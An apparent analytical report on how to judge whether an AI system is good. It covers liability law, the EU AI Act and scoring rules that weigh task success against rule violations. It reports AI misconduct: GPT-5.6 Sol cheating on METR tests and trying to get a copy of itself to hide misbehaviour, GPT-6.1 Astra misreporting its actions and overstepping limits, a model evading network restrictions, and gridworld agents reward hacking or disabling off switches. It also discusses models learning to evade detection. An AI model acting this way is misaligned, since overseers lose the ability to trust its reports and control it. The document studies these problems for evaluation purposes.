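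OpenAI has since made the same argument in a federal court in Florida, which it asked in October to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting on the ground that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). An earlier ruling against the company did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In that case, the judge ruled in April 2026 only that a family's federal suit could continue alongside a related one in a state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

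Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 order in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of any content on it. Meta expects to win on appeal.

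Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot, because the company's own model produces the words. The writing assistant's sentence telling the lonely man to stop answering his sister's calls was content. Its tendency to agree with whatever he said was arguably a design feature, since the company had kept the versions that people talked to longest, but that tendency could affect him only through sentences like that one.

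Some plaintiffs avoid the problem by suing over what the company promised. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. If a company advertises safety, a safety failure is also a failure to deliver what it advertised, so the two kinds of complaint overlap.

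### Expecting little and being owed little

Under a test based on expectations, a product is defective if it is less safe than people expect. If people get used to agents that break into servers, an agent that does so is no longer defective. Companies could then lower the legal standard by selling unsafe agents until nobody was surprised. If people instead expect a new technology to be perfect, the standard is too high. For either reason, we can't determine what a manufacturer owes by surveying what the public expects.

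The usual answer relies on the word "entitled". The European Parliament and Council require an objective analysis of the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not of what any particular person actually expects. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied this test to the case of patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. He held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, even though doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus and, for part of the period, had no test for it. In later cases about artificial hips, English judges agreed that the test concerns entitlement but were more willing to weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

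In *Product Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jane Stapleton objects that this is still circular, because a definition of "defective" should tell us what people are entitled to expect. She seems right that the word "entitled" doesn't supply a standard. It stops a company from relying on low expectations, but a judge still has to find the standard elsewhere, such as in a comparison of risks and benefits. The Law Commission similarly reports uncertainty about what courts should consider. Legislators can remove some of that uncertainty by specifying what a product must do.

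### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". These requirements are close to controllability as defined here, and they allow for the self-driving car that pulls over before it stops.

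Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If it keeps learning after release, its developer must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns. So to comply with the law, a hiring system must both rank applicants accurately and obey its overseers.

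These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, they may also help injured people under the Product Liability Directive. If a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court must presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A missing stop button could be enough for a court to presume a defect.

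The economist's research agent is probably not high-risk, because finding out what a government spent isn't one of the listed uses. If her employer used the same model to rank job applicants, the system built for that purpose would have to comply with both articles.

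## Put safety and control into a score

Legislators can require a stop button without working out how many correct answers it is worth. An evaluator who ranks research agents has to weigh safety against correct answers, because she needs a score for each agent and some of their runs include break-ins. Her scoring rule determines whether safety is part of how good an agent is, at least in her ranking.

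### Six rules

Suppose she gives an agent $N$ tasks and records two things about each task $i$. She sets $C_i$ to 1 if the agent completed the task and to 0 if it didn't. She sets $P_i$ to 1 if the agent stayed within its authority and to 0 if it broke a rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, defines its measures with the same two symbols. There are at least six ways to turn these records into a verdict:

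- **Ignore violations.** The score is the share of tasks completed, $\frac{1}{N}\sum C_i$.
- **Count violations as failures.** The score is $\frac{1}{N}\sum C_i P_i$, because the product is 1 only if the agent completed the task and broke no rule.
- **Discard runs with violations.** The score is $\sum C_i P_i \,/\, \sum P_i$, the completion rate among the remaining runs.
- **Subtract a penalty.** The score is $\frac{1}{N}\sum \left[C_i - \lambda(1-P_i)\right]$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is the number of completed tasks that one violation cancels.
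- **Require a minimum.** The agent keeps its completion rate if its share of violations, $\frac{1}{N}\sum(1-P_i)$, is no more than a limit $d$. Otherwise it gets no score.
- **Report separate scores.** The evaluator publishes the completion rate and the compliance rate, $\frac{1}{N}\sum P_i$, side by side.

Counting violations as failures is the plainest form of the constitutive view, since an agent that gets a figure by breaking in scores no higher than one that gets no figure. A penalty is a looser version, because an agent can make up for violations by completing enough tasks. Requiring a minimum expresses the threshold view, and separate scores express the separate-dimension view. An evaluator who ignores violations publishes only the task score, which is half of what the separate-dimension view requires.

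Discarding runs with a violation doesn't fit any of the four positions well. It is meant to measure skill, and the discarded runs count as no evidence either way. The context view gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, but it requires new tests for each setting, because an agent may do well behind a filter and badly with open internet access.

The evaluator can make $P_i$ account for control by setting it to 0 when an agent carries on after a stop command. She should calculate the failure rate from only the runs in which somebody gave that command. An agent that ignored 4 of 20 stop commands has a failure rate of 20%, even if she ran 100 tasks.

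### One pair of systems under every rule

System A completes 90 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by exceeding its authority. System B completes 75, one of them by exceeding its authority. Neither system breaks a rule in the tasks it fails.

| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore violations | 90% | 75% | A |
| Count violations as failures | 78% | 74% | A |
| Discard runs with violations | 88.6% (78 of 88) | 74.7% (74 of 99) | A |
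| Subtract 2 tasks per violation | 66% | 73% | B |
| Allow at most 2% violations | Excluded | 75% | B |
| Report separate scores | 90% completed, 88% compliant | 75% completed, 99% compliant | Neither |

A stays ahead even under the constitutive view's own rule, which counts violations as failures, because that rule makes a violation exactly as bad as an ordinary failure. A loses 22 tasks (12 violations and 10 failures), while B loses 26 (1 violation and 25 failures). Someone who thinks breaking into a server is worse than returning no answer needs a rule that penalizes violations more than failures.

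Discarding runs with violations is the most lenient way to treat them, apart from ignoring them, and it lets an agent raise its score by breaking the rules whenever it would otherwise fail. If A had also broken the rules in the 10 tasks it failed, it would have 78 runs left, all successful, and a score of 100%.

With a penalty, A scores $90 - 12\lambda$ and B scores $75 - \lambda$, so B is ahead when

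$$75 - \lambda > 90 - 12\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \tfrac{15}{11} \approx 1.36$$

A completes 15 more tasks than B and commits 11 more violations. Anyone who thinks one violation outweighs 1.36 completed tasks should prefer B. That judgment seems easy if the violations are break-ins and harder if they are more like spending worthless test coins. The evaluator can give each kind of violation its own penalty, but she can't avoid the judgment by leaving the penalty out, because that sets it to zero. A penalty above 7.5 tasks per violation makes A score worse than an agent that does nothing, and a penalty above 75 does the same to B.

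The 2% limit gives a clear result for A but a less certain one for B. B had one violation in 100 tasks, but a system whose true rate is 2% would have at most one about 40% of the time, so this is weak evidence that B's true rate is lower. For a test that a system with a 2% rate would pass less than one time in twenty, the evaluator needs 149 tasks without a violation.

### METR's three figures

The choice of rule made a much larger difference when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a 50% time horizon measures the length of a task, not how long a model can keep working. Roughly, METR gives a model tasks of various lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve passes a 50% success rate. METR defines cheating as improving a result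 by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The intervals show the uncertainty in the estimates that comes from the test's limited number of tasks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

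In the example of A and B, ignoring the violations raised A's score only from 78 to 90, because 12 runs in 100 can't change a completion rate by more than 12 points. A time horizon has no such limit. If a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, and those attempts count as successes, it may hardly fail at anything. The curve then falls to 50% only at task lengths far beyond those in the test. METR considers 270 hours well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

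Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as failures gives the narrowest interval, but the figure could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, or too high, if some cheating went unnoticed. METR calls none of the three figures robust, because so much depends on how it detects and treats cheating.

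The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol's figure would be more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6. METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

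### A score the agent never sees

Researchers worked on the same problem on a small scale long before agents could break into servers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds for reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent can see its reward, but the researchers grade it with a second, hidden function that also accounts for safety. The paper calls this the performance function, though it is closer to what this report calls quality.

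Two worlds are examples of the penalty rule. In one, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden function subtracts 30 points either way. In the other, the agent may have to push a box out of its path. The hidden function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't move it back.

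In a third world, the agent has to pass through a cell that halts it half the time, but it can take a detour to press a button that disables this off switch. An agent that only maximizes reward will press the button. The hidden function leaves out interrupted runs, so disabling the switch doesn't improve the agent's score on it. Leaving out those runs makes sense here because being stopped by people isn't the agent's fault, but it would make much less sense if the agent had caused the problem.

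Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs in these worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the hidden function whenever the two differed. Leike and colleagues defend grading an agent by a standard it never sees as fair, because this is likely to happen in real, safety-critical work too. The economist, for example, never told her agent to stay out of other people's servers.

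In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and tested four language models on them without telling the models the goal or the rules. In the world with the supervisor and the shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden function. If the supervisor was away half the time, as in the original, a model that always took the shortcut would show a gap of 15 points, so GPT-5-mini seems to have taken it in nearly every run. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

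They found that a good hidden score can also be misleading. In the off-switch world, a version of the Qwen3 model got about the highest possible hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the cell that halts the agent for an object to collect. It walked straight in and, after being shut down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". It let itself be interrupted only because it didn't understand what interruption was. An evaluator who saw only the score would have no reason to expect trouble in a world where the model recognised the switch.

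### Maximum reward under a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the minimum into training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the standard form, which for a single kind of cost is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. Later rewards and costs usually count for less. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the reward as measuring "task performance" and the cost as measuring "safety". The formula closely matches the threshold view, because a policy over the limit is ruled out however much reward it collects, and a policy under the limit gets no credit for reducing its cost further.

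Programs often solve this problem by turning the limit into a penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equivalent form:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right) \right]$$

The program alternates between adjusting the policy to increase the expression in brackets and adjusting $\lambda$, which tends to rise while violations are over the limit and fall while they are under it. The minimum and the penalty are therefore closely related. People can either set the penalty for each violation and accept however many violations result, or set the number of violations and let the program find the penalty.

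Suppose a company must keep its average violation rate at or below 2%, and sends each task at random to either A or B. It can send 1 task in 11 to A, which brings the violation rate to exactly 2% and the completion rate to about 76.4%. Raising the limit by one percentage point would raise the completion rate by about 1.36 points, and 1.36 is also the penalty at which the penalty rule ranks A and B equally.

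It also reveals a weakness in the rule. The 2% limit excludes A when the evaluator applies it to each system, but a company that applies it to the average can still use A for some of its tasks, and A can still enter people's servers during those tasks.

### Rare disasters

Averages are most misleading when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one agent does $10 of damage in every run, while another does none in 999 runs and $10,000 in the thousandth. Both average $10 per run, so they pass or fail any limit on expected cost together. A company that pays for the damage over millions of runs may not care which agent it uses, but a small clinic that could lose its records would.

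A test of 100 tasks would miss the second agent's disaster about 90% of the time. The evaluator can improve the rule by limiting the chance that a run does more than a set amount of damage, as the Pentagon limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. But she can't show by testing alone that the chance is very low. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence as before, she would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster.

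Even an ordinary violation rate can understate the risk to someone who uses the system often. If B's true rate is 1%, a person who gives it 100 tasks has about a 63% chance of at least one violation. An average success rate can also overstate how consistently a system succeeds. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted 555 business tasks three times each. It succeeded 85.5% of the time on average but succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of the tasks. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures this consistency as the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of several runs. An evaluator could measure compliance in the same way.

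### How far scores fall

Several recent benchmarks count violations as failures. Levy and colleagues, at IBM Research, gave three web agents 375 tasks in business software, along with rules such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. Their main measure, Completion under Policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking a rule. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under Policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Today's agents are stronger, but a real office may well have dozens of rules.

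Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce tested sixteen newer systems on simulated customer records. Each task has its own list of checks, such as which actions the agent takes, in what order, and which records it must leave alone. The agent must pass all of them. In one run, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply was correct, and it passed the checks on which actions it took and in what order. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. For the four systems they examined most closely, grading the reply alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

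A combined score doesn't show why a system lost marks, though. The Salesforce tasks include 165 with an explicit prohibition. On these tasks, the systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. In nearly three-quarters of the failures, the agent did nothing forbidden but did some of the work wrongly or left it undone. If the evaluator published only the 66.8%, readers might think the systems broke the rules a third of the time. Even someone who holds the constitutive view therefore has a reason to publish the separate results, as Banerjee and colleagues do.

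Coding scores can also hide security flaws when they measure only whether a program works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built around 150 known security flaws. The instructions describe what the program should do but never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the program works and whether an attack on it succeeds. Across six agents, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and withstood the attack.

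In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. A user who tried the feature would have found nothing wrong with it, but it failed all four security tests because the model had used a standard file reader that also executes instructions hidden in the file.

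Two other studies report drops of very different sizes. In *DualGauge* (2025), the strongest model wrote working Python programs for nearly 39% of tasks, but wrote programs that were both correct and secure for fewer than 15%. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller drop for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks.

| Test | System | Completed | Completed within the rules, or securely |
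|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Average of three web agents | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| *DualGauge* | Strongest model, in Python | Nearly 39% | Under 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured flaws that take a lot of code to fix, so their result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all code from AI agents is insecure.

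It also depends on what the user asks for. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. Even then, more than half of the programs were broken or insecure. It's hard to blame users for not asking, because few people who order a program think to say that strangers shouldn't be able to take it over.

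With Claude Code, a similar request for security reduced the share of working programs from 94.2% to 88.8% but raised the share that were both working and secure from 86.7% to 87.9%. The request therefore made the agent worse if insecure programs count as successes, and slightly better if they don't.

### Rewarding refusal

Wu and colleagues don't treat security alone as a measure of success, because a program that does nothing passes all their security tests. Similarly, an agent that refuses every task has a perfect compliance rate.

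The problem can be harder to spot when the score looks more sophisticated. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge uses a score called $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In this test 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

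$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690$$

That score beats five of the 21 real models in the study, although the program never reads the records. The evaluator can easily fix this flaw by averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records, which gives the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another test that Wang and colleagues examined, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when told to do it. The safety score doesn't depend on whether the model refused, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, yet it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. An evaluator who reports a safety score beside a performance score therefore has to say which test the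 safety score comes from.

Counting violations as failures removes the reward for refusing, because an agent that does nothing gets 0. Levy and colleagues recommend their measure partly for this reason. But the rule goes too far, since an agent that stops and asks for permission also gets 0, the same as one that breaks in. Leike and colleagues accepted a similar problem when they designed their hidden functions so that an idle agent could score lower than one that reached its goal unsafely. That ranking may be acceptable when the unsafe act is pushing a box into a corner, but it is hard to defend when the act is a break-in at a hospital.

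A better approach is to include tasks where the agent should refuse or ask, and to give it credit for doing so. Some of Banerjee and colleagues' tasks are like this. If the public pages don't contain the economist's figure, answering "I couldn't find it without access I don't have" should count as a success.

### Violations that the test can't see

All these scoring rules depend on the evaluator noticing violations. Suppose her checks catch only half of them. Then A actually committed 24 violations and B committed 2, so A completed 66 tasks within the rules and B completed 73. Counting violations as failures should have put B ahead, but the published scores of 78 and 74 put A first.

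Imperfect detection also makes cheating worthwhile. Take a task that an agent can't do honestly. If it gives up, it scores 0. If it cheats, it scores 1 when nobody notices and $1 - \lambda$ when somebody does. With a probability $q$ of being caught, its expected score is

$$q(1-\lambda) + (1-q) = 1 - q\lambda$$

Cheating therefore lowers the agent's expected score only if $\lambda$ is greater than $1/q$. If the evaluator catches half of all violations, the penalty for each one she catches must be greater than the credit for two completed tasks. Counting violations as failures amounts to a penalty of 1 here, so cheating still raises the expected score unless she catches every violation. This matters most if a developer uses the score to train the agent, because training reinforces whatever earns a higher score.

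Tests can miss violations that nobody thought to look for. Banerjee and colleagues grade an agent only on the checks listed for each task, so it could do something outrageous that isn't on the list and still pass. They also warn that an agent may avoid a forbidden action only because it lacked the necessary tool. Wu and colleagues replay attacks on a known flaw, so a program that withstands them may still have other flaws.

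Other violations may go unseen because the model hides them. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents and that they were fairly easy to see. But it could become *more* worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer that keeps retraining a model until the tests find nothing wrong could end up with either a well-behaved model or a secretive one, with the same compliance rate. METR says outsiders can't tell which by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

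### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tried to use outside tools even when that could create safety risks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different OpenAI model got round network restrictions during training on 20 September, so that incident doesn't count against Astra.

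The improvement and the deterioration may be connected. An agent that gives up less easily will more often look for a way around obstacles, including those that people put there on purpose. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

OpenAI cancelled the release despite the gains elsewhere because the model missed "the bar" on authority and on telling users what it had done. That looks like a minimum, as in the Cooper-Harper scale, where precision can't make up for the pilot's lack of control. Talk of a trade-off, however, suggests the penalty rule, under which enough persistence could make up for the occasional overstep. One decision can't settle which rule OpenAI used, because a large enough penalty would have had the same result. The two rules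 would lead to different decisions only if OpenAI later had a far more capable model with the same faults, which it would still have to shelve under a minimum.

A minimum for release is also weaker than the threshold view, which holds that nobody should call a model good until it meets the threshold. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the deterioration and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI can do that and still think GPT-6.1 Astra is a good model that isn't ready for customers.

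## Choose what "good AI" should tell the public

OpenAI's engineers can think of GPT-6.1 Astra as a good model without misleading anyone, because they know its faults. Most people who hear that a model is good have only that word to judge it by. So we can ask not only what "good AI system" already means, but also what meaning would be most useful when companies and evaluators talk to the public.

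### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means assessing a concept and trying to improve it instead of only describing how people use it. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Most people counted Pluto as a planet, but the astronomers wanted a definition that would still work as telescopes found more bodies like Pluto.

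The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes two concepts that a group may have for the same word. The manifest concept is the one people think they are applying, and the operative concept is the one that determines how they apply the word. A company's managers may sincerely say that a good model has to be safe, but decide which models to call good by their benchmark scores. Safety is then part of their manifest concept of a good model but not of their operative one.

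In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find a similar gap in how researchers use the term "AI safety". Many would agree that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Some reserve the term for research on catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others for research that uses the methods of safety engineering.

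Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad concept of AI safety best explains what the recognised research has in common and would best help to reduce harm. A concept limited to catastrophe leaves out much technical work on present models, and one limited to engineering leaves out the theoretical question of whether intelligent machines would seek power, though everyone recognises both as AI safety research. The authors also compare three imaginary research communities, each organised around one of the concepts, and conclude that the one that ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent does better than the two that rule out some projects in advance. Research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, they say, and would still come first if it prevented more harm.

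The comparison between communities seems too favourable to the broad concept. A definition of "AI safety" determines which projects belong to the field, but not which to fund first, so a community could adopt the broad definition and still fund whatever was fashionable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim only that concepts affect harm indirectly, through decisions about research and about which experts politicians consult. A new definition of "good AI" would likewise reduce harm only if it changed what people did.

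We can still borrow their method. Calling an AI "good" in public should help people decide whether to use a system or protect themselves from it, and give developers a reason to make systems safer. A definition that serves one of these purposes may not serve the other.

### Whether "assistant" already includes a value

We might not have to engineer anything if ordinary words for AI systems already had a value built into them. In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts, which they called dual-character concepts, have two sets of criteria: concrete features and the value those features usually serve. For the concept of a scientist, the features include running experiments and writing papers, and the value is the pursuit of knowledge.

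*Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes the original experiments. Participants read about George, who runs experiments and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They rated two statements on a seven-point scale, first that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and second that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. For terms like "scientist", people on average leaned slightly towards accepting both statements. For terms like "pharmacist", they accepted the first and rejected the second, even when the pharmacist cared only about her pay. For natural kinds, they rejected the first and accepted the second, as with a zoo's "zebra" whose DNA turned out to be a donkey's.

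Another of the 2013 experiments compared "good" and "true". Del Pinal and Reuter (2016) report in *Dual character concepts in social cognition* that "good" sounded natural with most job titles, but "true" suited some much better than others. For example, "a true bus driver" sounds odd in a way that "a true scientist" doesn't. When they repeated the test of "true" with 257 people, the average naturalness rating was 5.52 out of 7 for the jobs that Knobe and his colleagues had classed as dual-character and 4.71 for the other jobs. There was no sharp break between the two groups. From a further experiment with 899 people, Del Pinal and Reuter concluded that whether someone is a "true" artist depends more on devotion to the role than on skill.

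People might use "assistant" the way they use "scientist". Suppose a program books travel competently but secretly steers its user towards hotels that pay its developer. We would naturally say it is an assistant in one sense but not truly an assistant, because an assistant is supposed to work for you. "AI" seems different, since people who say a program isn't "true AI" usually mean it isn't very intelligent, not that it is dangerous. These are guesses, because nobody appears to have run the experiment with either word.

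Even if "assistant" passed the test, the result would support the constitutive view less than one might expect. The experiments connect the built-in value with being a *true* assistant, not a good one. That value would also probably be loyalty to the user, and the gym agent was fully loyal to its user when it removed a stranger from the waitlist.

Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual-character concepts exist at all. They ran three studies with 100 people each. In the first, they got the same pattern from terms that are supposed to lack a dual character. In one case, a translator writes a table of contents that lists wrong page numbers and essays that don't exist. Across such cases, on a scale from 0 to 100, people gave an average of 55 to the statement that there is a sense in which the term applies, and 62 to the statement that it doesn't truly apply.

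In the third study, Phillips and Plunkett kept ten of the original stories and changed only the conversation around them. One story was about Greg, who paints whatever is in fashion and cares only about money. People were torn over whether Greg was an artist when other artists were gossiping about him in a café, but were more willing to call him one when tax lawyers were deciding which of them should handle his case. Across all ten stories, average agreement that the term applied rose from 54 to 59, and agreement that it didn't apply fell from 49 to about 42.

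Phillips and Plunkett suggest that people apply whichever criteria matter to the conversation. If so, the economist's colleagues and the agency's security staff could disagree about whether the research agent is "good" without either group misusing the word. An evaluator who writes for both groups can't assume they will understand the word the same way.

### Which judgment comes first

If evaluators and companies tell the public that a good AI system is a safe one, people might check whether a system is safe before they call it good, and developers would have to make their systems safer for them to be called good. But people might instead see impressive results, conclude that the system is good, and infer that it is safe.

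Both responses depend on the same link between "good" and "safe". They differ in which judgment people make first, which probably depends on what people can see. The economist can check whether a figure is right, but she may never find out how the agent got it. Most users are in her position, so we have some reason to expect the false inference.

### What made people demand safer cars

Cars are the best-known case of the public coming to expect safety from a machine. In 1956 Ford advertised "Lifeguard" features, including a steering wheel designed to cushion the driver in a crash and, as an option, seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, as it had in 1955, before the campaign. Many people in the industry hastily concluded that safety doesn't sell. Still, drivers evidently went on buying cars without seat belts and thinking them good.

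Carmakers had mostly blamed crash injuries on bad driving. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader blamed the design of the cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. By September, Congress had passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. People did demand safety, but they got it mainly as voters, since buyers could hardly compare cars' crash protection when nobody published the information.

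The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s and later turned them into star ratings, which have had to appear on a new car's price label since 2007. Buyers could use the stars without anyone first settling whether a one-star car could be a good car. The separate-dimension view would report an AI system's safety in the same way.

The effect of such ratings on sales is hard to measure, because carmakers often improve crash protection when they redesign a model, and a redesigned model may sell better anyway. The ratings do reflect differences in safety. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002), Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars in European tests were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating.

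The effect on design is easier to see. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the car's front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first eleven cars it tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three were rated acceptable or better. Carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the IIHS repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there too.

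Carmakers had improved the side of the car that the test measured and often neglected the other side. An AI developer could similarly train an agent to leave alone only the kinds of server that evaluators use in their tests. The history of cars is therefore evidence that people will demand safety, and that manufacturers will respond, when an independent tester measures it and keeps changing the test. It is much weaker evidence that giving "good" a new meaning would have the same effect.

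### When success makes a system seem safe

Driver-assistance systems also provide evidence that a name can mislead. In 2019 the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five of these systems, giving the systems' names but not the manufacturers'. All five systems required the driver to keep paying attention. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each other name. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

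The name may not fully explain the survey's results, because Tesla's system was famous and some drivers had probably formed an opinion of it from the news. The survey also measured drivers' beliefs rather than their behavior on the road. But "Autopilot" describes what a system can do, and many drivers apparently took it as information about what was safe.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested a similar inference about AI. In one pilot study, 331 people in the UK read either that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than humans or that experts expect it never to match human intelligence. In another, 374 people read about a fictional system called OmegaAI, which either identified a promising vaccine within minutes or produced biological nonsense. Neither description of a successful AI mentioned its values or safeguards. Participants then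 rated the AI from 1 to 7.

| Rating | AI in general: unintelligent, then intelligent | Effect size | OmegaAI: fails, then succeeds | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 2.57, 3.20 | 0.48 | 2.72, 3.65 | 0.63 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26, 3.80 | 0.40 | 3.10, 4.63 | 1.13 |
| Dangerous | 4.05, 5.08 | 0.70 | 4.39, 4.07 | 0.22 |

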